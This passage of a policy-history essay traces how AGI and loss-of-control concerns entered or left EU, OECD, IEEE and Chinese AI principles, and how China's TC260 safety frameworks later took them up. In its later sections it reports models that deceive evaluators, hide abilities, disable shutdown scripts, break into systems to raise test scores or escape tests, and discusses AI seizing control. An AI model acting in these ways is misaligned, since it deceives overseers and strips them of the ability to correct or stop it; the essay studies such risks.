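The group's rules would have made such a threat effective, because members had to seek consensus and could vote only if that failed. They could also write a dissenting opinion, but nobody did, including Metzinger. Under these rules, a few determined members can get a passage removed if the others care more about unanimity than about the passage. A footnote recording both opinions is an easy way to keep everyone's support.

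Metzinger blamed industry for weakening the guidelines. Metzinger (2019) called them "strongly industry-dominated" in slides dated 19 March 2019, the last day of the group's last meeting. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 people from companies and three from lobbying associations among the 52 experts, but only four specialists in ethics. Their count supports the complaint in general, but the group had two separate disputes, and industry seems to have played a different part in each.

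One dispute was over "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to propose some. Their list included autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, and automatic identification by face recognition. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC told the journalists that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobbying association Digitaleurope, had made sure the term "red lines" was removed. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment. Smuha points out that the final text still treats some rights as absolute, and that a system should not go ahead in its proposed form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists.

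The other dispute was over AGI, and the reported opponents were academics. Smuha writes that divisions on this subject often did not follow the lines between industry, academia and civil society. Those lines were not always clear, since Floridi disclosed that Google Europe, which was also in the group, had funded some of Floridi's research. But researchers could doubt that superintelligence belonged in practical guidelines without a company's encouragement. Dan Weld had raised a similar objection when signing the Asilomar principles.

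Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about long-term risk, helped Metzinger prepare other material near the end of the process, but none of it reached the final text (Haggstrom, 2019, *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*).

Metzinger nevertheless thought the guidelines were the best in the world and that "the United States and China have nothing comparable". In extracts from the same article, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he complained that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks" and rejected China as an acceptable source for serious ethical discussion. The Beijing text, published about six weeks later, went further on AGI than the guidelines he had signed, because it mentioned AGI in its main body.

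### The OECD's expert group

The OECD lists 55 members of the expert group that prepared its principles. Governments sent 31 of them, and the European Commission sent two. Thirteen were invited experts, and the others represented business, trade unions, civil society and technical bodies. The group met four times. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology hosted one meeting, and the United Arab Emirates' ministry for AI hosted another.

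Some members must have known the long-term safety agenda well. Jack Clark was policy director of OpenAI, whose charter is about AGI, and Verity Harding co-led DeepMind's ethics unit. Konstantinos Karachalios, managing director of IEEE's standards association, was also a member, and version 2 of IEEE's Ethically Aligned Design was public throughout the group's work.

The OECD AI Principles show no sign of this contact. It is not known whether Clark, Harding or Karachalios suggested mentioning AGI or badly chosen objectives. Two people from AI companies could not have imposed a subject on a group made up mostly of government delegates, and governments then had to approve the text. A subgroup on "What is AI", moderated by a Slovenian researcher and a Mexican regulator, presumably worked on the definition of AI, with its assumption that people define a system's objectives.

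The connection with the European Union's group is better documented. According to Smuha, several people belonged to both groups, and the OECD adopted the European group's concept of "trustworthy AI". The European draft came out about two months before the OECD experts' last meeting, so some of them were involved in the European group's argument about AGI at the time. This makes it less likely that the OECD left out AGI because nobody had thought of it. They may have preferred not to restart the argument at the OECD, but nobody has published evidence that they did.

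No member of the OECD group that drafted the principles came from China. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Russia took part despite not being OECD members, and Russia sent two people. The OECD does not say whether it invited China. China endorsed the five principles through the G20 in June 2019, but no Chinese expert had helped to write them. The phrase "unreasonable safety risk" in the principles is therefore not evidence that Chinese officials had thought about safety in the same terms.

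### Who wrote and who endorsed the Beijing text

Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence led their release. Tsinghua University, Peking University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance endorsed them on the day they were released.

Accounts differ over whether companies signed too. The academy names no individual company, though its list of endorsers ends with "etc." Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the research institutes had released the text together with an industrial league "involving firms like Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent". Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* lists the three companies themselves as endorsers. The academy and Xinhua were closer to the event, and their accounts are consistent with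 each other. Most likely the league endorsed the principles and Digital Watch's summary left out the league and named only its members.

Baidu belonged to an alliance that signed a call for research on AGI and superintelligence, which is a much weaker commitment than signing it directly. If Baidu itself had signed, its critics could reasonably have asked what research it had done. Baidu's own four principles do not mention the subject.

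Zeng's earlier work explains several unusual features of the text. In December 2018, Zeng and two colleagues published a comparison of principles that included a recommendation on AGI, and the clause on long-term planning follows that recommendation. "Optimizing Symbiosis" resembles the mutual consideration in Zeng's Harmonious AI Principles.

Zeng's team included the Asilomar AI Principles in its comparison, so Zeng had read the ones on value alignment, catastrophic risk and self-improving systems before leading the work in Beijing. Both texts cover AGI and include a warning about a race, but the Beijing text leaves out catastrophic risk and the argument that a machine's goals could be dangerous.

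Ignorance of the agenda can't explain these omissions. Zeng may have deliberately left out the argument about goals because Zeng thought machines' lack of understanding was the deeper problem. The endorsers may also have preferred milder language, or Zeng may have expected them to. The academy has said who led the work and who endorsed the result, but not what changed during drafting. If someone in Beijing had objected to a stronger passage, as members of the European group did, the final text would not show it.

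The national principles are harder to trace because the text that DigiChina translated names the expert committee but not its members. Zeng has served on this committee, so the national call for research on "more advanced AI" could plausibly derive from the Beijing text's clause on AGI. It is still unclear who proposed the call or who chose the vaguer term.

### Contact through books, translations and joint work

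Much of the documented contact between Chinese researchers and the long-term safety agenda came through reading. A Chinese edition of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* appeared in 2015, the year Huang Tiejun wrote about a "superbrain". Huang co-wrote the 2021 paper on the risks of AGI that drew on the book. Chinese readers could also find a translation of the Asilomar principles, but it was unreliable.

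Before 2019, English-speaking researchers read Chinese work less often than Chinese researchers read English work. They depended on a few translators, such as Jeffrey Ding and the DigiChina team, and could easily have missed a Chinese argument about superintelligence that nobody had translated. A Chinese computer scientist who read English, however, could follow the whole English-language agenda.

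The clearest joint work came after the main sets of principles. *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-Cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020) had five authors: Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, Jess Whittlestone and Yang Liu at Cambridge, and Yi Zeng and Zhe Liu in Beijing. ÓhÉigeartaigh directed the Cambridge centre on existential risk that had taken part at Asilomar. The paper shows that Zeng was working directly with people from the agenda by 2020, but not when the contact began or whether it influenced the Beijing text.

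The five authors argued that people often underestimate how much misunderstandings, as opposed to fundamental disagreements, undermine trust between East Asia and the West. They added that countries can cooperate without agreeing on everything, and can agree on a practical measure for different reasons. For example, one government might require an off switch to protect individual rights and another to preserve social order. The authors recommended publishing key documents in several languages and exchanging researchers.

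Translating anquan only as "security" could give English readers the wrong impression of China's national principles. Metzinger also dismissed China as a source of ethical discussion shortly before the Beijing text appeared. A few good translations could have corrected both impressions.

Misunderstanding can also hide a disagreement. The Beijing academy's phrase "conform to human values", for example, can look like a reference to misaligned objectives, and a clearer translation would make the two sides look less similar. The European experts had no language barrier, since they worked on one English text for nine months, but they still could not agree whether AGI was a risk. This suggests that disagreement within one region can be at least as hard to overcome as misunderstanding between two regions.

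### Which resemblances contact explains

The table compares the main resemblances with the evidence for how they arose.

| Resemblance | Evidence of contact | What it explains |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE's AGI chapter and the long-term safety agenda | The committee's chairs worked for MIRI and the Future of Life Institute | Nearly all of the resemblance |
| The European draft's section on longer-term concerns and the agenda | Metzinger knew the agenda's literature and had used similar wording before | The footnote on consciousness, and probably the rest |
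| "Trustworthy AI" in the European and OECD texts | Several experts sat on both groups | The shared term |
| AGI and a race in the Beijing and Asilomar texts | Zeng had studied the Asilomar principles | Why both subjects appear, but not the milder wording |
| Research on future AI in the Beijing and national texts | Zeng also served on the national committee | Possibly the subject, but not the choice of "more advanced AI" |
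| Robustness and reliability in the OECD and Chinese texts | No direct contact between the drafters is known | Nothing; a common source in engineering is more likely |
| Human takeover in the industry alliance's pledge and shutdown in IEEE's AGI chapter | None is known | Nothing; companies selling robots and vehicles had their own reasons |

Contact explains the mentions of AGI much better than it explains the requests for safe products. Only a few people introduced AGI into these documents, and most of them can be named: Bourgon and Mallah at IEEE, Metzinger in Brussels and Zeng in Beijing. The subject reached the published text when one of these people led the drafting, but most of it ended up in a footnote when that person was one member of a large group that had to reach consensus.

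The OECD fits this pattern less clearly, because it is unknown whether anyone there argued for including AGI. The evidence on Chinese companies is also incomplete. Tencent's research institute discussed AGI and superintelligence in July 2019, but it is unclear whether its staff took the subject from Bostrom, from the Beijing text published two months earlier, or from China's own debate about strong AI.

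## What was done with the principles afterwards

Mentioning superintelligence in a set of principles matters only if someone later acts on it. Critics raised this problem soon after the Beijing AI Principles came out. TechNode found the principles hard to take seriously while the Chinese state was running mass surveillance systems in regions with ethnic minorities. It also pointed to a 2018 paper, partly funded by a Chinese science foundation, on AI models that could identify a person's ethnicity. It argued that the world needed concrete examples, not "fluffy, feel-good utterances".

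Calling the principles public relations implies that they are both insincere and vague. TechNode criticized the drafters only for vagueness, and credited them with a good record and with meaning what they wrote. But sincere drafters at a research institute have no power over the police, and the clause saying that research on superintelligence "should be encouraged" is so vague that no one could be shown to have violated it.

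### An experiment on a code of ethics

McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether reading a code of ethics changes what people do. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and saw a short version of the code. For each of 11 dilemmas taken from real cases, everyone then chose one of two actions or "unsure".

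The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write such software, as were 21 of the 56 who had not. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more, since none of the 19 students who mentioned it would write the software. But McNamara and colleagues did not assign that knowledge at random, and students who follow such news may differ in other ways.

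The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, only a difference of roughly 20 percentage points or more would have been statistically significant. The control group had also read a reminder about ethics, so the experiment compared a specific code with a general appeal.

It also measured individuals a few minutes after they had read a text, whereas AI principles are more likely to work through institutions. A standards body can turn a clause into a technical requirement, a ministry can fund research under it, and a regulator can copy it into a rule, even if no developer is influenced by reading it. Whether the principles had such effects depends on what IEEE, the OECD and the Chinese authorities did next, and on whether they would have done it anyway once ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

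### IEEE's standards

IEEE began a series of standards projects alongside Ethically Aligned Design. The best known became IEEE 7000-2021, which sets out a process for dealing with ethical concerns while designing a system. An organisation that follows it has to study how people will use the system and whom it will affect, then find out which values matter to those people and rank them. It also has to turn the values into requirements, design the system according to the risk of violating them, and keep the process transparent. The standard applies to all kinds of systems, not just AI, and gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms.

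For the care robot, a team would interview residents and might find that they rank privacy highly. It could then write a requirement that the robot tell no relative about a missed tablet without consent, and look for ways the design might break that rule. This is close to the method in Ethically Aligned Design's chapter on embedding values. The team might also discover that the robot can earn its points by tipping tablets into a bin, but only if someone happened to think of that possibility. The AGI committee had wanted developers to look for this kind of gap between an objective and what its designers meant.

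Project P7009, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, is closer to the AGI chapter. Its scope includes procedures for measuring, testing and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong. The AGI committee had also asked for systems that fail gracefully. But fail-safe design is an old engineering idea that guards against broken parts, as when a train's air brakes come on automatically if the pressure drops. Corrigibility concerns a system that works very well and has a reason to disable such a safeguard, and P7009's scope does not include that problem.

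IEEE had started both projects by 2017, so later events do not explain them. IEEE's ethics work therefore had consequences, but they came from its chapter on values and from ordinary safety engineering. Little of the AGI chapter survived except what engineers would have wanted without it.

### The OECD's expert group on AI futures

In 2023 the OECD set up an expert group and asked it to consider the possible long-term arrival of AGI, which the OECD's principles had left out. The OECD reported a broad consensus among experts that "the possibility of AGI should be planned for". It also mentioned concern about whether people can ensure that increasingly general systems are "safe and aligned with human values". In 2019, the European Union's experts had been unable to agree that AGI was a risk.

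Stuart Russell co-chairs the group with Francesca Rossi of IBM and Michael Schönstein, a German government specialist in foresight. Russell's argument about misaligned objectives is central to the long-term safety agenda, so his role gave supporters of that agenda direct access to the OECD, which they may have lacked in 2019. The group has little power, though. It meets for 90 minutes every six to eight weeks and informally advises the working party of government delegates, who do not have to follow its advice. It planned to produce meeting summaries and reports, including one with policy recommendations.

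The OECD presents the futures group's work as helping to implement its AI principles, and opens the group's terms of reference with a sentence from their preamble. That sentence is about AI transforming societies and economies, not about safety. The principles did help create the structure the group belongs to, because governments needed a body to oversee them, and in 2020 the OECD formed a network of experts to advise that body. But the OECD added the futures group to the network three years later, in the year after ChatGPT came out, and the group's remit names generative AI. Large language models therefore explain better than the principles why the OECD took up the subject. They also better explain why governments added a clause on overriding systems to the principles in 2024.

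### "Controllable" in China before ChatGPT

The clearest follow-up to any of the Chinese principles came in September 2021, when the expert committee behind the national principles, 国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会 (2021), issued a set of ethical norms with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. The committee gave "refining and implementing" the 2019 principles as one of its purposes, so the evidence for the link goes beyond similar wording.

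The norms were much more specific about what "controllable" meant. In 2019 the committee had asked for systems that people could audit, supervise and trace. Now it said that people have the right to stop using an AI system and to halt its operation at any time, and that AI must always remain under human control. Suppliers also had to be ready to help "relevant parties" intervene in a system in accordance with the law, which probably gave the authorities a right to step in.

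Domestic politics might explain this change. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* connected the norms with the government's campaign to rein in large technology companies, and a right to refuse or leave an AI service fits that campaign well. ChatGPT and the AI Safety Summit can't explain the change, because both came later. CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) notes that the committee specified no punishments or means of enforcement.

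The concern with long-term risk did not develop in the same way. In the norms, the committee listed privacy, prejudice, discrimination and fairness as the concerns it had taken into account, and did not repeat its 2019 call for research on "more advanced AI". The norms would have been the natural place to do so, which suggests that the 2019 call did not start a steady official interest in superhuman systems.

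Later Chinese policy documents kept the same vocabulary. In November 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, the Chinese government called for "safe, reliable, controllable" AI in its *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance*. President Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for safety, reliability, controllability and fairness, according to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on managing AI risks by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The initiative also combined wording from 2019, about AI that people can audit, supervise, trace and trust, with wording from 2021, about AI that always remains under human control.

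### Loss of control in the safety frameworks

In September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) broke with the 2019 principles by warning that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans". TC260 is the national committee for cybersecurity standards, and China's internet regulator guided its work. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), this was the first time China had included an explicit scenario of this kind.

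Most of the list could have come from Bostrom's work. The exception is self-awareness. It belongs to the Chinese debate about strong AI, which often focused on consciousness.

TC260 did not yet have much of a remedy for uncontrollable AI, which it listed last among the "ethical risks", after discrimination and upheaval in the social order. Its technical measures for that group were to check training data and outputs for discrimination, and to equip systems in key sectors with emergency controls. Checking for discrimination is irrelevant to a machine that seeks power, and emergency controls help only if the machine lets people use them. TC260 also asked developers for "effective and reliable alignment algorithms", which is value alignment in something like the technical sense. In another passage it asked them to align their "design, R&D, and application processes" with people-centred values,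 which is the social sense again.

A year later TC260 revised the framework, adding the risk that AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence before seeking power, and a principle on preventing loss of control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that a new appendix requires both ultimate human control and value alignment. The remedies also became more concrete. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes a call for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

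TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, and raises the question of whether its speed and direction might escape human foresight and control. It also lists "behaviour that departs from expectations" as a risk of the models themselves. To complete a task or reach a goal, a model may take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. The examples include models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working.

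This is the danger that Soares and colleagues described in 2015, and it no longer depends on consciousness. TC260 notes that an agent may start a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal. The care robot that behaves well only while staff are watching would fit this category, but no Chinese set of principles from 2019 covered it.

TC260 justified each version by pointing to new technology. It tied the second to reasoning models and small open models that had advanced "beyond expectation", and the third to agents that carry out tasks instead of answering questions. It cited recent incidents as evidence of unexpected behaviour, including models that broke into real systems to improve their test scores. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. None of this evidence was available when the 2019 principles were written.

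The AI Safety Summit is a weaker explanation than the technology. In November 2023, China signed the summit's declaration, which mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and possible catastrophic harm. Signing may have made it easier for officials to write about loss of control. But the first framework's stated purpose was to carry out Xi's initiative, which came two weeks before the summit, and later versions went well beyond the declaration.

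Individuals may have provided some continuity. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the committee that wrote the national principles, co-authored *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in May 2024 with Bengio, Hinton and others, including two prominent Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin. The paper warned of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Xue may have changed his mind in the intervening five years, as many people did, so the paper does not establish that "more advanced AI" in the principles referred to this concern. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* expresses doubt that academic debate has had much influence on Chinese policy.

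The frameworks still use anquan about as broadly as in 2019. In version 3.0, foreign export controls on chips count as an AI safety risk in the same chapter as models that resist shutdown. The frameworks also remain non-binding. Sheehan and Singer point out that China's binding AI rules have mainly served to control political content, though they expect technical standards to follow from the frameworks faster than in the United States. Some rules on agents have appeared since. Under guidelines of May 2026, described by The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, and leave the final decision with the user.

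### What companies promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments of the industry alliance that had drafted the 2019 pledge. They promised to set up safety teams, test models by attacking them before release, protect data and support research on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The same alliance was behind both documents, but the practices in the 2024 commitments are those that Western developers of large language models had adopted in the meantime. The 2019 draft had not mentioned safety teams or adversarial testing.

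Zhipu, a Beijing developer of language models, had gone further in May 2024 by joining the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. Signatories agreed to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with similar thresholds for managing frontier risks, including loss of control. The idea probably came from the Seoul commitments rather than the Chinese principles of 2019, none of which contained thresholds.

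### Official statements in 2026

Xi spoke about human control again in July 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai. One of his four points was to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure that AI is anquan kekong, the heading of the fifth 2019 principle. He also said that AI should "always remain under human control", repeating the 2021 norms and his own 2023 initiative.

An essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, was much blunter. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), published under the pen name Qing Yuan, discussed deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons before turning to something "even more alarming". According to the essay, frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals that differ from human expectations and even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the same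 passage again on 27 November in a shorter article.

The mention of goals matters more than the mention of survival, because several Chinese scientists had already feared for human survival in 2018 but usually blamed a machine with a mind of its own. Qing Yuan blamed goals that people did not intend. The essay also calls for using humanity's common values to "shape the values of AI". This treats values as something an AI system itself can have, whereas the 2019 principles had asked only that the development of AI conform to human values.

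It is unclear how far the essay represents official policy. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, and adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view. The Chinese term for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay's more routine sentences are not independent evidence either. The one about keeping AI under human control appears almost word for word in Framework 3.0, and both seem to follow Xi's speech.

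The essay's proposals are also milder than its warning. Qing Yuan suggested that countries begin with less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and did not ask anyone to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers still largely see AI as powerful but governable.

Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, is the obvious candidate for a link with 2019. In January, the Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily* (2026), published a conversation with him about why the world was paying attention to superintelligence, which gave him a much larger audience than he had in 2019. It is unknown whether he influenced Qing Yuan. AI agents had repeatedly broken out of tests over the previous year, so an author would not have needed a seven-year-old text to raise the subject.

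The six questions bring out which parts of the Chinese position moved.

| Question | Ethical norms (2021) | Framework v1.0 (2024) | Qiushi essay (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name AGI or superintelligence? | No | No | No, but it names an intelligence explosion |
| Does it treat an AI's objectives as a source of danger? | No | No, though it asks for alignment algorithms | Yes |
| Does it ask that people be able to override or shut down a system? | Yes | Not explicitly; it asks for human control and emergency measures | Not explicitly; it asks for human control |
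| Does it mention catastrophic or irreversible harm? | No | By implication, since AI might seize control | Yes, a threat to human survival |
| Does it call for research on future risks? | Unclear; it refers to potential risks in general | No | Not specifically |
| Does it warn against a race? | No | No | No |

Framework 3.0 would also count as a "yes" on objectives and on catastrophic harm, since in it TC260 calls for research into shared rules on "catastrophic risks".

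The last row has moved the other way. The Beijing academy warned of a "malicious AI race" in 2019, but none of these later texts took it up. By 2026, Chinese officials were describing the leading American models as a danger to China's infrastructure, and a state newspaper had dismissed Anthropic's appeal to slow AI development as a "Cold War" tactic. The Straits Times reports one Chinese warning about an arms race that year, from a diplomat at the United Nations, but it concerned military AI.
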